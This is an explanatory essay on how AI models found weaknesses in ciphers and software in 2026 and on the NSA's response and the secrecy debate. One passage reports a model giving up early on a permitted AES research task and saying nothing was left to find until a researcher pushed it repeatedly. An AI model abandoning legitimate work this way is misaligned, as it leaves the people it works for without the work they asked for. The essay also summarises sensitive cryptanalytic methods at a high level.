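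The overlap was larger in *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026), where seven models searched part of Windows. Their 110 findings covered 70 distinct flaws. For 77 of the findings, another model had examined the same function at least as early in its own search. Because the models were looking in the same places, they could produce many more duplicates if they became modestly better at recognising flaws. They also found about a quarter (58 of 228) of the flaws that Microsoft fixed in that version over the following nine months. A few findings may have come from fixes that a model had seen in training.

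Once one AI has found a flaw, much cheaper ones can often find it too. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) describes a May test on six bugs linked to Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model. GPT-5.5 found three, Claude Opus 4.7 found one and Kimi K2 found none. In July, *HoF-Bench* (2026) reported on 95 flaws that AI had discovered in real software. Ten models, all weaker than the best available, together found 84. Three inexpensive models found 70 for $66. Both tests used code already known to be flawed, which makes the search easier than it would be for someone who didn't know where to look.

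None of these studies gives a yearly rate to replace those from 2017, and software flaws are still only a partial guide to ciphers. The evidence shows that a flaw found with a widely available AI model is unlikely to stay secret for long, because other people can give the same model the same task. A weakness found with a model nobody else has should stay secret longer, but only until someone builds a comparable model. In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses in cryptography now in use, each using its own unreleased models.

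Axelrod and Iliev, with the trade in zero-days in mind, had worked out that more searching lowers persistence and therefore the threshold, so holders use what they have sooner and on less important occasions. If AI raised the yearly risk of losing an unused break above a third, the holder in the worked example would do best to use it at the first opportunity, even for stakes of 1.

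## What has AI achieved against ciphers so far?

The flaws that AI models found in Linux and Windows were programmers' mistakes. In 2026 researchers also used AI to attack ciphers themselves, and published results on targets ranging from a wartime Enigma message to the mathematics behind the newest encryption standards. None of these results lets anyone read traffic encrypted with a cipher in current use.

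### An Enigma message from 1941

On 10 July 1941 a German radio station sent an 82-letter Enigma message, now known as MVUEH, to the quartermaster of the SS division Totenkopf. Codebreakers had been trying to read it since 2005. In September 2026 Carter Leffer told GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, to try to break any of the unsolved messages on the website Crypto Cellar Research. It solved MVUEH within two days. In *The MVUEH Break*, the cryptanalyst Frode Weierud (2026) confirmed the solution and described how the model reached it.

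GPT-6 Astra chose the message on its own. In 2017, someone had solved the next message in the station's log, and the model inferred that the two might be related. It took a repeated place name, ROSENOWROSENOW, as its crib, wrote its own Enigma simulator and bombe, and searched for settings that fitted. According to *How we recovered a 1941 Enigma message*, the investigators' own account, the other 68 letters and the message's header then served to test the result. In the message, the sender asked for his route of march and an immediate reply by radio.

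The two messages were almost identical, though their keys differed even in rotor order. Bletchley had also got many of its cribs from Germans who sent the same text twice under different keys. MVUEH had gone unsolved partly because its published transcription contained errors, and partly because the left-hand rotor moved near the end of the message, which rarely happens. Weierud thought the work would have taken a human researcher weeks or months.

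AI models soon helped to solve other old messages. In a comment on Schneier (2026), *GPT-6 Astra Breaks an Old Enigma Message*, Weierud reported that Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, had helped to break a 63-letter Enigma message on 20 September, with a common signature as the crib. *GPT-6 Astra Solves a WWI German Radio Cipher* (prinz, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra also solved a German radio message from the First World War.

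The break is impressive as automation. The model picked a promising target, looked up archive records, wrote the software and kept going when its first approaches failed, all of which used to take skilled people. But the method was Turing's, and modern computers had made it easy to search Enigma's possible settings long before 2026. The break is therefore weak evidence that AI can defeat ciphers that experts designed to resist computers.

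### HAWK

HAWK is a digital signature scheme rather than a cipher, so breaking it would not reveal any messages. Its designers meant it to resist quantum computers. NIST was considering it as a future standard, and it had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview found a much faster attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000.

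HAWK depends on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. To recover the private key, an attacker has to work out how two descriptions of the same lattice fit together. Earlier researchers had proved that this would be easier if the lattice had a certain kind of symmetry, in the sense that a square grid looks the same after a quarter turn. They had not established whether an attacker could find such a symmetry in HAWK's lattice, but Mythos Preview found one.

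Several copies of the model worked on the problem together. One rejected the key idea too early, a second made it work, and they exchanged messages until they agreed. The person in charge knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly advised on keeping notes and choosing software.

Anthropic's figures are for HAWK-256, a small version meant for testing. The Hacker News (2026) gives the figures for the two larger versions. The times below assume a trillion operations a second:

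| Version | Best attack before | New attack | Time before | Time now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | 2^64 | 2^38 | 7 months | 0.3 seconds |
| HAWK-512 | 2^150 | 2^108 | 5 × 10^25 years | 10^13 years |
| HAWK-1024 | 2^288 | 2^182 | 2 × 10^67 years | 2 × 10^35 years |

A single processor doing a billion operations a second would need under five minutes to complete the attack on HAWK-256, down from 585 years. Real attacks take longer because each counted operation may need many processor steps. The larger versions of HAWK are still far too hard to break.

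The security levels in the table fall by only 28 to 41 per cent, although Anthropic describes the attack as cutting HAWK's key strength in half. The attack does roughly halve the block size, which is the size of the smaller lattice problems an attacker has to solve along the way.

Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and published it on 28 July. The next day, the designers confirmed the attack and withdrew HAWK from NIST's process. They could have restored its strength by doubling the size of the keys, but HAWK would then have lost much of its appeal compared with other schemes.

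People have broken candidates for NIST standards before. One attack broke the candidate SIKE in an hour on a laptop. The new development is that someone who didn't specialise in the subject could get such a result in a few days for the price of a luxury car. It is harder to estimate how often a similar search would succeed, because there are two successes but no count of the failures.

### AES

Anthropic's second result that July concerns AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. AES-128, the version with a 128-bit key, scrambles each block of data in ten rounds. Cryptographers often attack versions with fewer rounds to see how much margin the full cipher has. Mythos Preview made the best attack on seven rounds 200 to 800 times faster.

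The earlier attack works from both ends. The attacker builds a huge table of partial results in advance, then calculates from the other direction and looks for a match. At one stage, he has to try 256 values to find each match. Mythos Preview devised a fingerprint for the table entries that is the same for all 256, so the attacker no longer has to try each one. The fingerprint takes more work to calculate, but the model made up for this by reducing the work elsewhere.

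The 800-fold speedup reduces the work by less than ten bits, and even the faster attack is useless in practice. The attacker would first have to get the victim to encrypt 2^105 messages of the attacker's choosing under one key, which would take over a trillion years at a trillion messages a second. The attack also doesn't cover the cipher's last three rounds.

How the model found the attack may matter more than the attack itself. Its early runs ended with messages explaining that AES was too well studied for anything to be left to find. A researcher told it that models tend to give up on this problem and need a lot of prompting, and later sent three more messages over about three days, urging it to look for something new. The model produced the main idea within a week. Two researchers then needed nearly a month to convince themselves that it was right. The HAWK attack was much easier to check,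 because running the program shows whether it recovers a key.

AI has made more progress against ciphers that fewer people have studied. LEA, an international standard for small devices, has 24 rounds. The previous best published attack on 13 of them needed 2^98 pairs of messages and 2^86 steps. Anthropic reported one that needs fewer than 2^30 messages and runs in under an hour on a desktop computer. The full cipher remains unbroken, but this is a far bigger improvement than the one against AES, and it suggests that searching for weaknesses would be more productive in obscure ciphers than in famous ones.

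### The lattice papers of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography by an internal research model. They matter more than the work on HAWK because lattices are also the basis of ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two NIST standards designed to resist quantum computers. Software uses ML-KEM to agree on keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures. The main web browsers already support ML-KEM.

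Both standards use structured lattices, whose description repeats a pattern. The pattern makes keys shorter but also gives an attacker something to exploit. The most practical attacks had ignored the pattern, as Ryan (2026) explained in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*. The main new paper contains a quantum algorithm that uses the pattern and runs in quasi-polynomial time.

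That term describes how the work grows with n, the size of the problem. In a polynomial algorithm it grows like a fixed power of n, such as n³. In an exponential one it grows like 2^n, so adding one to n doubles the work. A quasi-polynomial algorithm lies between them. Its work grows like n raised to the power log n, which is eventually more than any fixed power but far less than 2^n:

| n | n³ | n^(log n) | 2^n |
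|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2^24 | 2^64 | 2^256 |
| 1,024 | 2^30 | 2^100 | 2^1,024 |
| 65,536 | 2^48 | 2^256 | 2^65,536 |

The exponents in the table leave out a multiplier that grows with the number of structured pieces in the lattice. Without it, the first row gives 2^64 steps for both standards, since n is 256 in each, and a rich state could manage that. If the multiplier were 16, for instance, the count would be 2^1,024.

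*Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) puts the cost of using the new attack against even the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA at far more than 2^1,000 quantum operations. The assessment comes from the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, some of whom saw the papers two weeks early. Older attacks need vastly less work and are still impractical. The stronger versions of both standards add pieces while keeping n at 256, which makes the new attack even harder. The attack also needs a large quantum computer, which nobody has built.

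The panel advised organisations to keep moving to the new standards, since a quantum computer could break the older public-key methods far more easily. It expected somebody to improve the attack soon but did not know whether the improved attack would work at the sizes in use.

NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) reported that three independent researchers had confirmed the result. Cryptographers did not seriously dispute it, but they disagreed about how worrying it was. Before the paper came out, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) wrote in *Now It Can Be Told* that some of the new systems were "not really 'post-quantum' at all". He expected the field to fall back on unstructured lattices, despite their larger keys. After seeing the paper, he added in an update, quoted by Tsai (2026) in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*, that the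 effect on encryption might depend strongly on whether anyone could reduce the resources needed for the extra pieces. Ben-Sasson (2026), in *Will AI really defeat cryptography?*, saw no immediate threat but argued against relying on one kind of mathematics. He runs a company whose technology uses hash functions, which he recommended as an alternative.

The cr.yp.to blog's *Understanding lattice risks* (2026) quotes a defender of ML-KEM who pointed out in June that no known attack gained anything from the lattice's structure at the standard's actual sizes. That was still true in December, but the result showed that the structure can help an attacker at some sizes, which wasn't known in June.

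The other results were more reassuring. Anthropic found no better way to attack the main lattice systems with ordinary computers, or the unstructured ones with quantum computers. Some of its findings strengthened the case for unstructured lattices. *An AI-found attack on lattice cryptography* (2026) notes that the weaknesses Anthropic and OpenAI were keeping secret that week are a separate matter.

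### Why refuting the Exponential Time Hypothesis did not break encryption

In late October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an AI-generated proof that the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false. The hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, a logic puzzle with n variables, each true or false, and a list of conditions such as "A is true, or B is true, or C is false". The task is to decide whether any choice of values satisfies all the conditions.

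Trying every choice takes 2^n steps. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) describes a 1985 algorithm that needs about 1.6^n, which is still exponential. The hypothesis, proposed in 1999, was that every algorithm must take at least 2^(cn) steps on the hardest puzzles, for some fixed c above zero, but the new algorithm takes fewer. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) gives its exponent as roughly n × log log n / √(log n), which grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n.

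This sounds dangerous because a codebreaker can write almost any cipher as a 3-SAT puzzle. The unknown bits of the key become variables, the steps of the cipher become conditions, and a solution gives the key.

The hypothesis was about the worst case, the hardest puzzles of each size. A cipher, however, needs a randomly chosen key to be hard to find. A type of puzzle could have a few very hard examples and be easy the rest of the time, which would make it useless for encryption. So the hypothesis would not have proved any cipher secure even if it were true, and disproving it removed no guarantee of security.

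But that is only part of the answer, because an algorithm that copes with the hardest puzzles also copes with the ones that come from ciphers. The ciphers are protected because the gain appears only with an absurdly large number of variables. Fortnow's formula leaves out a constant multiplier. If that multiplier is 1 and the logarithms are to base 2, then at 65,536 variables log n is 16, and the square root and logarithm of log n are both 4. These cancel, so the new algorithm is no better than trying every choice. On the same assumptions, it would overtake the 1985 algorithm at about 2^85 variables and halve the exponent of 2^n only at 2^256 variables.

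Turning a cipher into a puzzle also adds variables, because the intermediate steps need variables in addition to those for the key. Suppose a cipher with a 128-bit key becomes a puzzle with 10,000 variables. The formula then gives more than 2^10,000 steps, whereas trying every key takes 2^128. The algorithm would do better only if the missing constant were below about 1/80. Fortnow predicted in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version of the algorithm would ever beat the methods practical 3-SAT programs already use.

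The refutation has reached cryptography in theory. *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách* (kjfriedo) reports that researchers in Bochum soon posted an algorithm for ordinary computers that takes less than exponential time on the problem behind elliptic-curve cryptography. That system uses short keys because of the belief that no such algorithm exists for well-chosen curves. In November, *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026), which lists ChatGPT as the author, applied the same approach to structured lattices. The paper rules out any practical use because the sizes at which the method would pay off are "astronomical". As with the lattice papers, the result changes how fast the attack's running time grows with key size, but not the computation needed at real key sizes.

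### How modern ciphers differ from Enigma

GPT-6 Astra needed a guess at fourteen letters to break the Enigma message. Designers of modern ciphers assume that an attacker knows far more than that and can even choose what the victim encrypts. The seven-round attack on AES assumes the attacker has 2^105 such chosen messages and still fails against the full cipher, so knowing the text of a routine weather report or a repeated signature would not help.

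Operators' habits also matter much less. Software picks the keys at random, so a tired operator can't choose AAA. Bad random numbers will produce weak keys, but that is a fault in a particular program, and its maker can fix it.

The Germans also relied largely on the officers who ran Enigma to judge its security. AES, by contrast, has been public since before its adoption in 2001, and academics can make their names by finding flaws in it. The same openness let reviewers find the weakness in HAWK before anyone depended on the scheme, although experts had missed it for two years.

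The 2026 results also suggest that AI is more likely to find weaknesses in public-key methods than in ciphers like AES. Public-key methods need a mathematical link between the two keys, and the attacks on HAWK and on structured lattices both exploited patterns in the mathematics behind that link. AES needs no such link, so its designers were free to avoid such patterns. After a week's work and a billion words and word fragments of output, the model had improved the attack on a weakened version of AES by a factor of a few hundred.

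### Flaws in software and devices

Coding errors can make a sound cipher insecure in practice. Before Mythos Preview found the HAWK attack, it had discovered such errors in several major cryptographic libraries, the shared code that other programs use for encryption. An attacker could exploit some of them without solving any hard mathematical problem.

Careful checking doesn't remove all such errors. Symbolic Software (2026) describes a fault in libcrux, a library whose developers use mathematical proofs to verify their code. In November 2025 Filippo Valsorda reported that, given the same starting number, its version of ML-DSA produced different results on different computers. The fault was in libcrux's code, not the ML-DSA standard, and it meant some users weren't running the algorithm as specified.

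Mistakes also occur in how designers put the pieces together, a step between the mathematics and the code. In *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, Olejnik and Naskrecki (2026) had AI agents produce large numbers of possible attacks on published designs, then discarded any that failed an exact test. The remaining attacks broke eight designs. One was a digital version of a sealed envelope, which the sender could open to show any message they liked. Another was a voting system in which voters under pressure could no longer hide how they had voted. In every case the attack bypassed the underlying hard problem without solving it, as the bombe had bypassed the plugboard.

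An attacker who gets into a phone can read messages before the phone encrypts them or after it decrypts them, without breaking the cipher. For a state that wants one minister's messages, this will usually be easier than making a mathematical discovery. But the attacker has to get into each device separately and risks leaving traces, and the manufacturer can fix the flaw with an update. This method is also little help with intercepts from years ago if the phones that sent them have since deleted both the messages and the keys. To read those, a state would need a weakness in the encryption itself, as codebreakers had with the Venona telegrams.

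## What happened when AI labs found undisclosed weaknesses in 2026?

On 2 December 2026 the NSA told the operators of America's most sensitive government networks to replace their public-key encryption much sooner than planned. It explained that AI companies had privately reported discoveries affecting some of the systems in use. It named neither the companies nor the systems, but within hours an outside cryptographer worked out from its instructions which systems it probably meant.

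### From rumour to confirmation

The companies had been talking to the government since the summer. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA they were progressing much faster than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not cracked the encryption, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The government asked them to pause this work. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal it.

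VandeHei thought it was unclear whether all three companies complied. In *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Geo News, two people said that all three had. One dated Anthropic's pause to October, and both dated Google's to November. Anthropic still published its lattice papers on 30 November, so either the pause covered only new research or it had exceptions.

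The public knew none of this in late November, when rumours spread that an AI had broken RSA (Rivest-Shamir-Adleman), an encryption method that relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. Tangermann (2026) recalled in *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols* that Anthropic's lattice papers seemed at first to explain the rumours.

On the day the papers came out, however, the news site The Information reported that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, had told staff to stop using the company's AI on problems that might break cryptography. *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (int08h, 2026) quotes his warning that a breakthrough could "melt the internet". Chen listed factoring, discrete logarithms (the problem behind Diffie and Hellman's method and elliptic curves), lattice problems, and the family of logic puzzles that includes 3-SAT. Almost every public-key method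 in use depends on one of the first three, so readers could not tell from the list whether OpenAI had found anything, or where.

Two days later the US government issued two statements that were hard to reconcile. In its own press release, the NSA called the discoveries, together with quantum computing, "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. In a joint statement with two other agencies, it said recent advances did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". The statements differed partly because the press release was for people who have to keep secrets for decades and the joint statement was for everyone else. The NSA had also issued its warning sooner than even the companies expected, according to VandeHei, so the agencies may not have had time to agree on a tone.

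Readers could not yet tell whether the warning was about Anthropic's lattice papers. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) pointed out two signs that it was not. The NSA had referred to "companies" in the plural, and it still recommended the lattice standards.

Ollie Whitehouse, chief technical officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, soon told the Financial Times that the discovery was new and valid. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the centre said it concerned other algorithms, which were in current use. Whitehouse saw no immediate threat. The NSA had briefed the centre, so the centre's confirmation may not have been independent. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the centre's chief executive, Richard Horne, wanted organisations with sensitive data to speed up their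 move to post-quantum encryption but advised most users to take "a measured approach".

On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that the discoveries were theirs (Anthropic, 2026). They said that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and had always existed. They did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and were unrelated to the lattice papers. The companies had reported the weaknesses promptly and consulted the government on what to disclose and when. They did not name the affected systems, and said they would not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.

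The two companies also did not say whether they had found the same weakness. If they had, one company rediscovered the other's secret within months, which would be strong evidence that such secrets no longer last. If the weaknesses were different, there are at least two of them, and we cannot tell from this case how long either would have stayed secret.

### What the advisory gave away

Along with its press release, the NSA published an advisory telling operators to inventory their encryption and look particularly for certain algorithms. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026), published the same day, Filippo Valsorda used the list of algorithms to infer what the companies had found. Valsorda maintains the cryptographic code of the Go programming language.

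The elliptic curves P-256 and Curve25519 use numbers of about 256 bits and have a security level of 128 bits. They protect much of the web's traffic, and messaging apps such as Signal and WhatsApp have long used Curve25519. P-384 and P-521 use larger numbers and have higher security levels. The NSA told operators to look for every elliptic curve except P-384 and P-521, and for some related methods that mostly use numbers of about 256 bits. It did not tell them to look for RSA.

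| Method | What the NSA told operators | What Valsorda inferred |
|---|---|---|
| P-256, Curve25519 | Find and replace | Probably broken or much weaker than thought |
| P-384 | Acceptable as a stopgap | Perhaps safe for now |
| RSA, 3,072-bit keys | Acceptable as a stopgap | Perhaps safe for now |
| RSA, 2,048-bit keys | Only for some old systems | A last resort |
| ML-KEM, ML-DSA | Move to these now | No new cause for concern |

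Valsorda also thought the attack ran on ordinary computers. A new quantum algorithm would be a significant threat only if quantum computers had also improved greatly, and the NSA mentioned no such progress. He suggested that "immediate and widespread" might mean that the attack was barely practical and that few organisations could afford it.

The list is weaker evidence than it looks. The NSA had told operators to check for algorithms missing from its two approved lists, and P-256 had been missing since 2015. Nadim Kobeissi of Symbolic Software made this objection on the day of the advisory. Matishak and Martin also noted that the NSA had not called any of these algorithms broken and had approved none of them for national security systems. An official who knew nothing about the discoveries could have written the same list. The objection also applies to RSA, because the agency had approved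 3,072-bit keys in 2015.

Other details are harder to explain this way. The advisory allows 2,048-bit RSA in some old systems, although RSA of that size has a standard security level of 112 bits, lower than that of P-256. The NSA may just have recognised that a lot of old equipment can't use anything else. The agency also accepted hybrids, which it had previously recommended against. A hybrid combines an old method with a new one so that an attacker has to break both. Valsorda thought the NSA had changed its mind because a hybrid was the quickest replacement available.

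Schneier (2026), in *NSA Urging Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, was surprised by the advice to change systems at all. Cryptographers have studied the post-quantum methods for much less time than the older ones, so he would have expected AI to find more weaknesses in the newer methods. He thought urging everyone to adopt them made sense only if the older methods had a specific problem, and he concluded that someone had broken elliptic-curve systems. He later added that a reliable source had told him P-256 was broken, but noted that cryptographers use "broken" more broadly than other people do. For example, they would call seven-round AES broken even though nobody could carry out the attack on it.

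Google's plans fit this reading. On 3 December its Chrome team announced that from 15 March 2027 the browser would stop trusting P-256 keys belonging to certificate authorities, the organisations that vouch for the identity of websites. Google had taken part in the talks with the NSA, so its engineers may have known more than they said, or they may have been following the advisory like everyone else.

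Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University, thought Valsorda's analysis was the best available. In SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026), he inferred that an AI system had devised an algorithm "about good enough" to threaten the smaller curves. He was more surprised that the NSA still accepted RSA, which suggested to him that AI had made no progress on factoring. He also thought most people had less to fear than the NSA, which has secrets it wants to keep for 75 years or more. He didn't much mind, for example, who could read his Amazon purchase history by then.

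Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, went further and told engineers to assume that the problem affected RSA too (Constantin 2026, *Prince*). He said that Cloudflare had received a briefing, so he may have known something the others did not. Or he may just have been cautious, since everyone will have to replace RSA before large quantum computers arrive. Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, thought people were reading too much into the advisory and called the move a strategic priority, not an emergency.

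A weakness in 256-bit elliptic curves is the most likely explanation, because the advisory, Schneier's source and Google's plans all point to it. But these clues are not fully independent, and neither the NSA nor the companies have confirmed it. No public evidence shows how serious the weakness is.

The NSA could hardly have avoided revealing something, because operators can't replace weak algorithms unless someone tells them which ones to look for, and any rival can read the same instructions. A foreign laboratory now has a good reason to use its own models to study 256-bit curves, whether or not Valsorda is right.

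### Did the NSA already know?

Some people suspect that the NSA knew of the weakness long before the AI companies did, because of how its approved lists changed over time. In 2005 the agency urged users of RSA to move to elliptic curves. In 2015 it advised suppliers that had not yet switched not to spend much money on doing so, and to prepare for quantum-resistant methods instead. That year it also dropped the elliptic curve P-256 from its approved list and brought RSA back.

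Neal Koblitz, one of the inventors of elliptic-curve cryptography, and Alfred Menezes examined the possible reasons in "A Riddle Wrapped in an Enigma", where they wrote that P-256 had "mysteriously vanished". Wang (2026), in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, thinks the NSA had found an expensive but workable attack on 256-bit curves by 2015, and had to give up the secret in 2026 because AI could now find the attack too. Wang says Menezes suspects the same.

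Wang points first to the security levels on the 2015 list. The NSA required 192 bits from elliptic curves but only 128 from RSA and Diffie and Hellman's method, as if it distrusted elliptic curves in particular. A more ordinary explanation is that the agency was removing 128-bit systems in general, since it also dropped AES-128 and a widely used 256-bit hash function that year. RSA was the exception because, the NSA said, some old systems would be around for much longer than it had planned. The agency had told suppliers not to spend money on leaving RSA, so it more or less had to let them keep using it.

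The NSA said it was moving away from elliptic curves because of progress in quantum computing research. Wang does not believe this, because in 2015 nobody was remotely close to building a machine that could break either elliptic curves or RSA. But an agency that must keep secrets for 75 years has to plan for machines that are decades away. Wang also acknowledges researchers' estimates that breaking elliptic curves would take a smaller quantum computer than breaking RSA.

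Wang also points to hybrids, which combine an elliptic curve with a post-quantum method. The NSA and GCHQ resisted them for years, saying they were complicated and less efficient. Wang finds this unconvincing because the elliptic curve adds very little overhead, and he suggests that the agencies knew the elliptic-curve half was worthless. Valsorda instead thinks the NSA's sudden acceptance of hybrids makes it more believable that it had only wanted to keep things simple. A hybrid with a worthless half should also still be as safe as the post-quantum method alone, so secret knowledge of a break would have given the agencies little reason to oppose hybrids.

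Wang also noted that NIST announced plans in 2017 to standardise Curve25519, and claimed that it never did. That claim is at least partly wrong, because NIST's standards include Ed25519, a signature scheme that uses the curve.

Wang's best argument is about P-384. New attacks usually improve, so he asks how the NSA could be confident that this one would not soon reach larger curves if the agency had only just heard of it. One possible answer is that the companies had been in contact with the agency since the summer, which may have given its mathematicians time to work out how much more computation the attack needs as curves get larger. Another is that the NSA is not so confident, since it accepted P-384 only as a stopgap and told everyone to move to other methods as fast as they could.

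The NSA has kept such secrets before, including differential cryptanalysis. But IBM had designed DES, which the public used, to resist that technique. In Wang's account, the agency protected government secrets and left the public exposed for at least eleven years. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, considers the question impossible to answer without access to classified information. Even the documents Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 contained very little about the NSA's codebreaking, so the lack of direct evidence doesn't count for much either way. Wang's theory is possible but unproven, since the agency's stated reasons explain most of what it did in 2015.

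### How governments choose between use and disclosure

The suspicion arises because the NSA both reads foreign communications and protects the US government's own. Bletchley could keep its methods secret without leaving British messages open to the same attacks, because Britain did not send its own secrets on Enigma. Today Americans and their rivals often use the same public encryption methods. If the NSA warns Americans about a weakness, it also alerts its foreign targets, but if it keeps quiet, anyone else who finds the weakness can use it against Americans.

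American officials have often decided whether to get a weakness fixed by asking whether "nobody but us" could exploit it. Michael Hayden, who directed the NSA until 2005, gave the example of an encryption flaw that only someone with acres of supercomputers could use. He did not think the agency was obliged to get such a flaw fixed. An agency might have reasoned the same way about the 1024-bit primes in the Logjam research, because only a rich state could attack them.

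The "nobody but us" idea is much harder to apply to a weakness that AI has found. Two American companies found weaknesses separately, and one of Reuters' sources mentioned estimates that Chinese models were only 90 days behind American ones. If those estimates are right and a Chinese laboratory looks in the same place, "nobody but us" might be true for about three months. If Valsorda is right that few organisations could afford the attack, a government might keep it to itself even after others discover the idea behind it, although China can also afford a great deal of computing.

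The United States has a formal procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, for deciding whether to tell a product's maker about a software flaw. Officials from several departments weigh the flaw's value to intelligence against the danger to the product's users. The process attracted public attention in 2014 because of Heartbleed, a bug in the most popular encryption library that exposed passwords and keys. Bloomberg reported that the NSA had known about the bug for at least two years and used it, but the agency denied this. The White House published the rules for the process in 2017.

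Soghoian thinks the process favours secrecy and probably does not cover attacks on the mathematics of cryptography. It fits them badly because the maker of flawed software can send out an update, whereas nobody owns the mathematics of elliptic curves, and replacing the curves everywhere takes years. The process governs what officials do with flaws the government knows about, so it doesn't stop a company from publishing its own discovery. Anthropic and OpenAI consulted the government about what to disclose, but the process did not require them to.

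On 6 December Reuters reported that the NSA was considering a rule that would give it a first look at any significant finding in AI codebreaking. It was also considering security clearances for people in the AI industry who do sensitive work on cryptography, and limits on what commercial users can do with the models. The NSA had already sent its proposals to the companies, but Reuters could not find out whether the proposals would be formal requirements or which agency would enforce them.

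Seeing a finding first would help the NSA warn the operators of government networks. VandeHei considers the NSA the only federal agency with the skills and staff to handle an unexpected encryption crisis. But early access would also let the country's best codebreakers exploit the finding before anyone else could act on it, while the agency decided whether to tell the public.

Earlier attempts to control cryptography did not last. In the 1980s the NSA wanted a committee to review academic cryptography papers before publication. In the 1990s the US government treated strong encryption software as a weapon, and investigated Phil Zimmermann for three years after his encryption program PGP spread abroad. The engineer Phil Karn could export Schneier's cryptography textbook, but needed a licence to export its code on a floppy disk. The government relaxed the export rules in 2000. Those rules mostly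 restricted tools for protecting messages, whereas the new proposals would restrict research into breaking that protection.

### The dispute over secrecy

Soghoian's main complaint is that the people who have to act don't know what is wrong. NIST, which sets the civilian standards, published only a short statement on 3 December, which named no algorithms and did not seem to address the private discoveries. As he understands it, the experts who know the details have promised to keep them secret and would lose access to further information if they spoke. Everyone else has to rely on blog posts and rumours. Soghoian expects a rushed upgrade to cost more than a planned one and to knock some important systems offline. He adds that if the NSA knew of the weaknesses and kept quiet, the rush was avoidable, and people outside the intelligence agencies should have had a say in the decision to keep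 quiet.

The companies said they test their models' ability to attack cryptography before release because finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. They defended their silence on the grounds that publishing the method now would give it to attackers while most of the internet still depends on the affected systems. They have also restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and increased safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that the government was right to decide "who sees what when".

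Keeping the method secret is easier to justify than keeping the names of the affected algorithms secret. An attacker who learns only that P-256 is weak still has to find the attack, and many have probably guessed the name already. The name matters more to defenders, because Prince's advice and Valsorda's conflict over RSA, and an engineer whose equipment can't yet run the post-quantum methods needs to know whose advice is right. But foreign laboratories would know for certain from an official list where to look, and the agencies may think that keeping them unsure for a few months justifies the confusion among defenders.

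A separate argument concerns whether the research itself should stop. Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer, wrote in Fortune on 4 December that slowing legitimate research would not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. Anthropic and OpenAI cited her the next day in a joint statement, adding that "American labs are not the only research labs". Both companies had reportedly paused their own research, and the remark suggests that they wanted the pause to end.

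Soghoian agrees with her about foreign competition. He told Reuters that the NSA's plan would fail because foreign companies would do the research that Americans could not, and that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math". This is probably true over several years, but the NSA may only want enough time to replace the weak systems. A pause could also leave less for China to steal. But it stops American laboratories from learning whether the attack can be improved, or whether the recommended replacements have weaknesses of their own.

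The pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months, according to one of Reuters's sources. If China is 90 days behind, that delay is about two-thirds of the American lead. The other source said some foreign cryptographers worried that the government would classify their own work and forbid them to read it.

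## Does the move to quantum-resistant encryption end the advantage?

The NSA responded to the undisclosed weaknesses of 2026 by speeding up the move to quantum-resistant encryption, which governments had already planned because of quantum computers. Once a country has replaced its old public-key methods, a rival that has broken those methods can no longer read its new messages. But the rival can still read any old messages it has stored, and many organisations won't finish the move until the 2030s.

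### What a quantum computer could break

In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor devised an algorithm that would let a quantum computer factor large numbers quickly. It turns factoring into a search for a repeating pattern. For example, to factor 21, one can divide the powers of 2 (2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and so on) by 21. The remainders are 2, 4, 8, 16, 11 and 1, and then they repeat, so the pattern has a period of six. Half of six is three, and 2³ is 8, which has 7 and 9 as neighbours. 21 is divisible by 7 and shares the factor 3 with 9, so 21 is 3 × 7.

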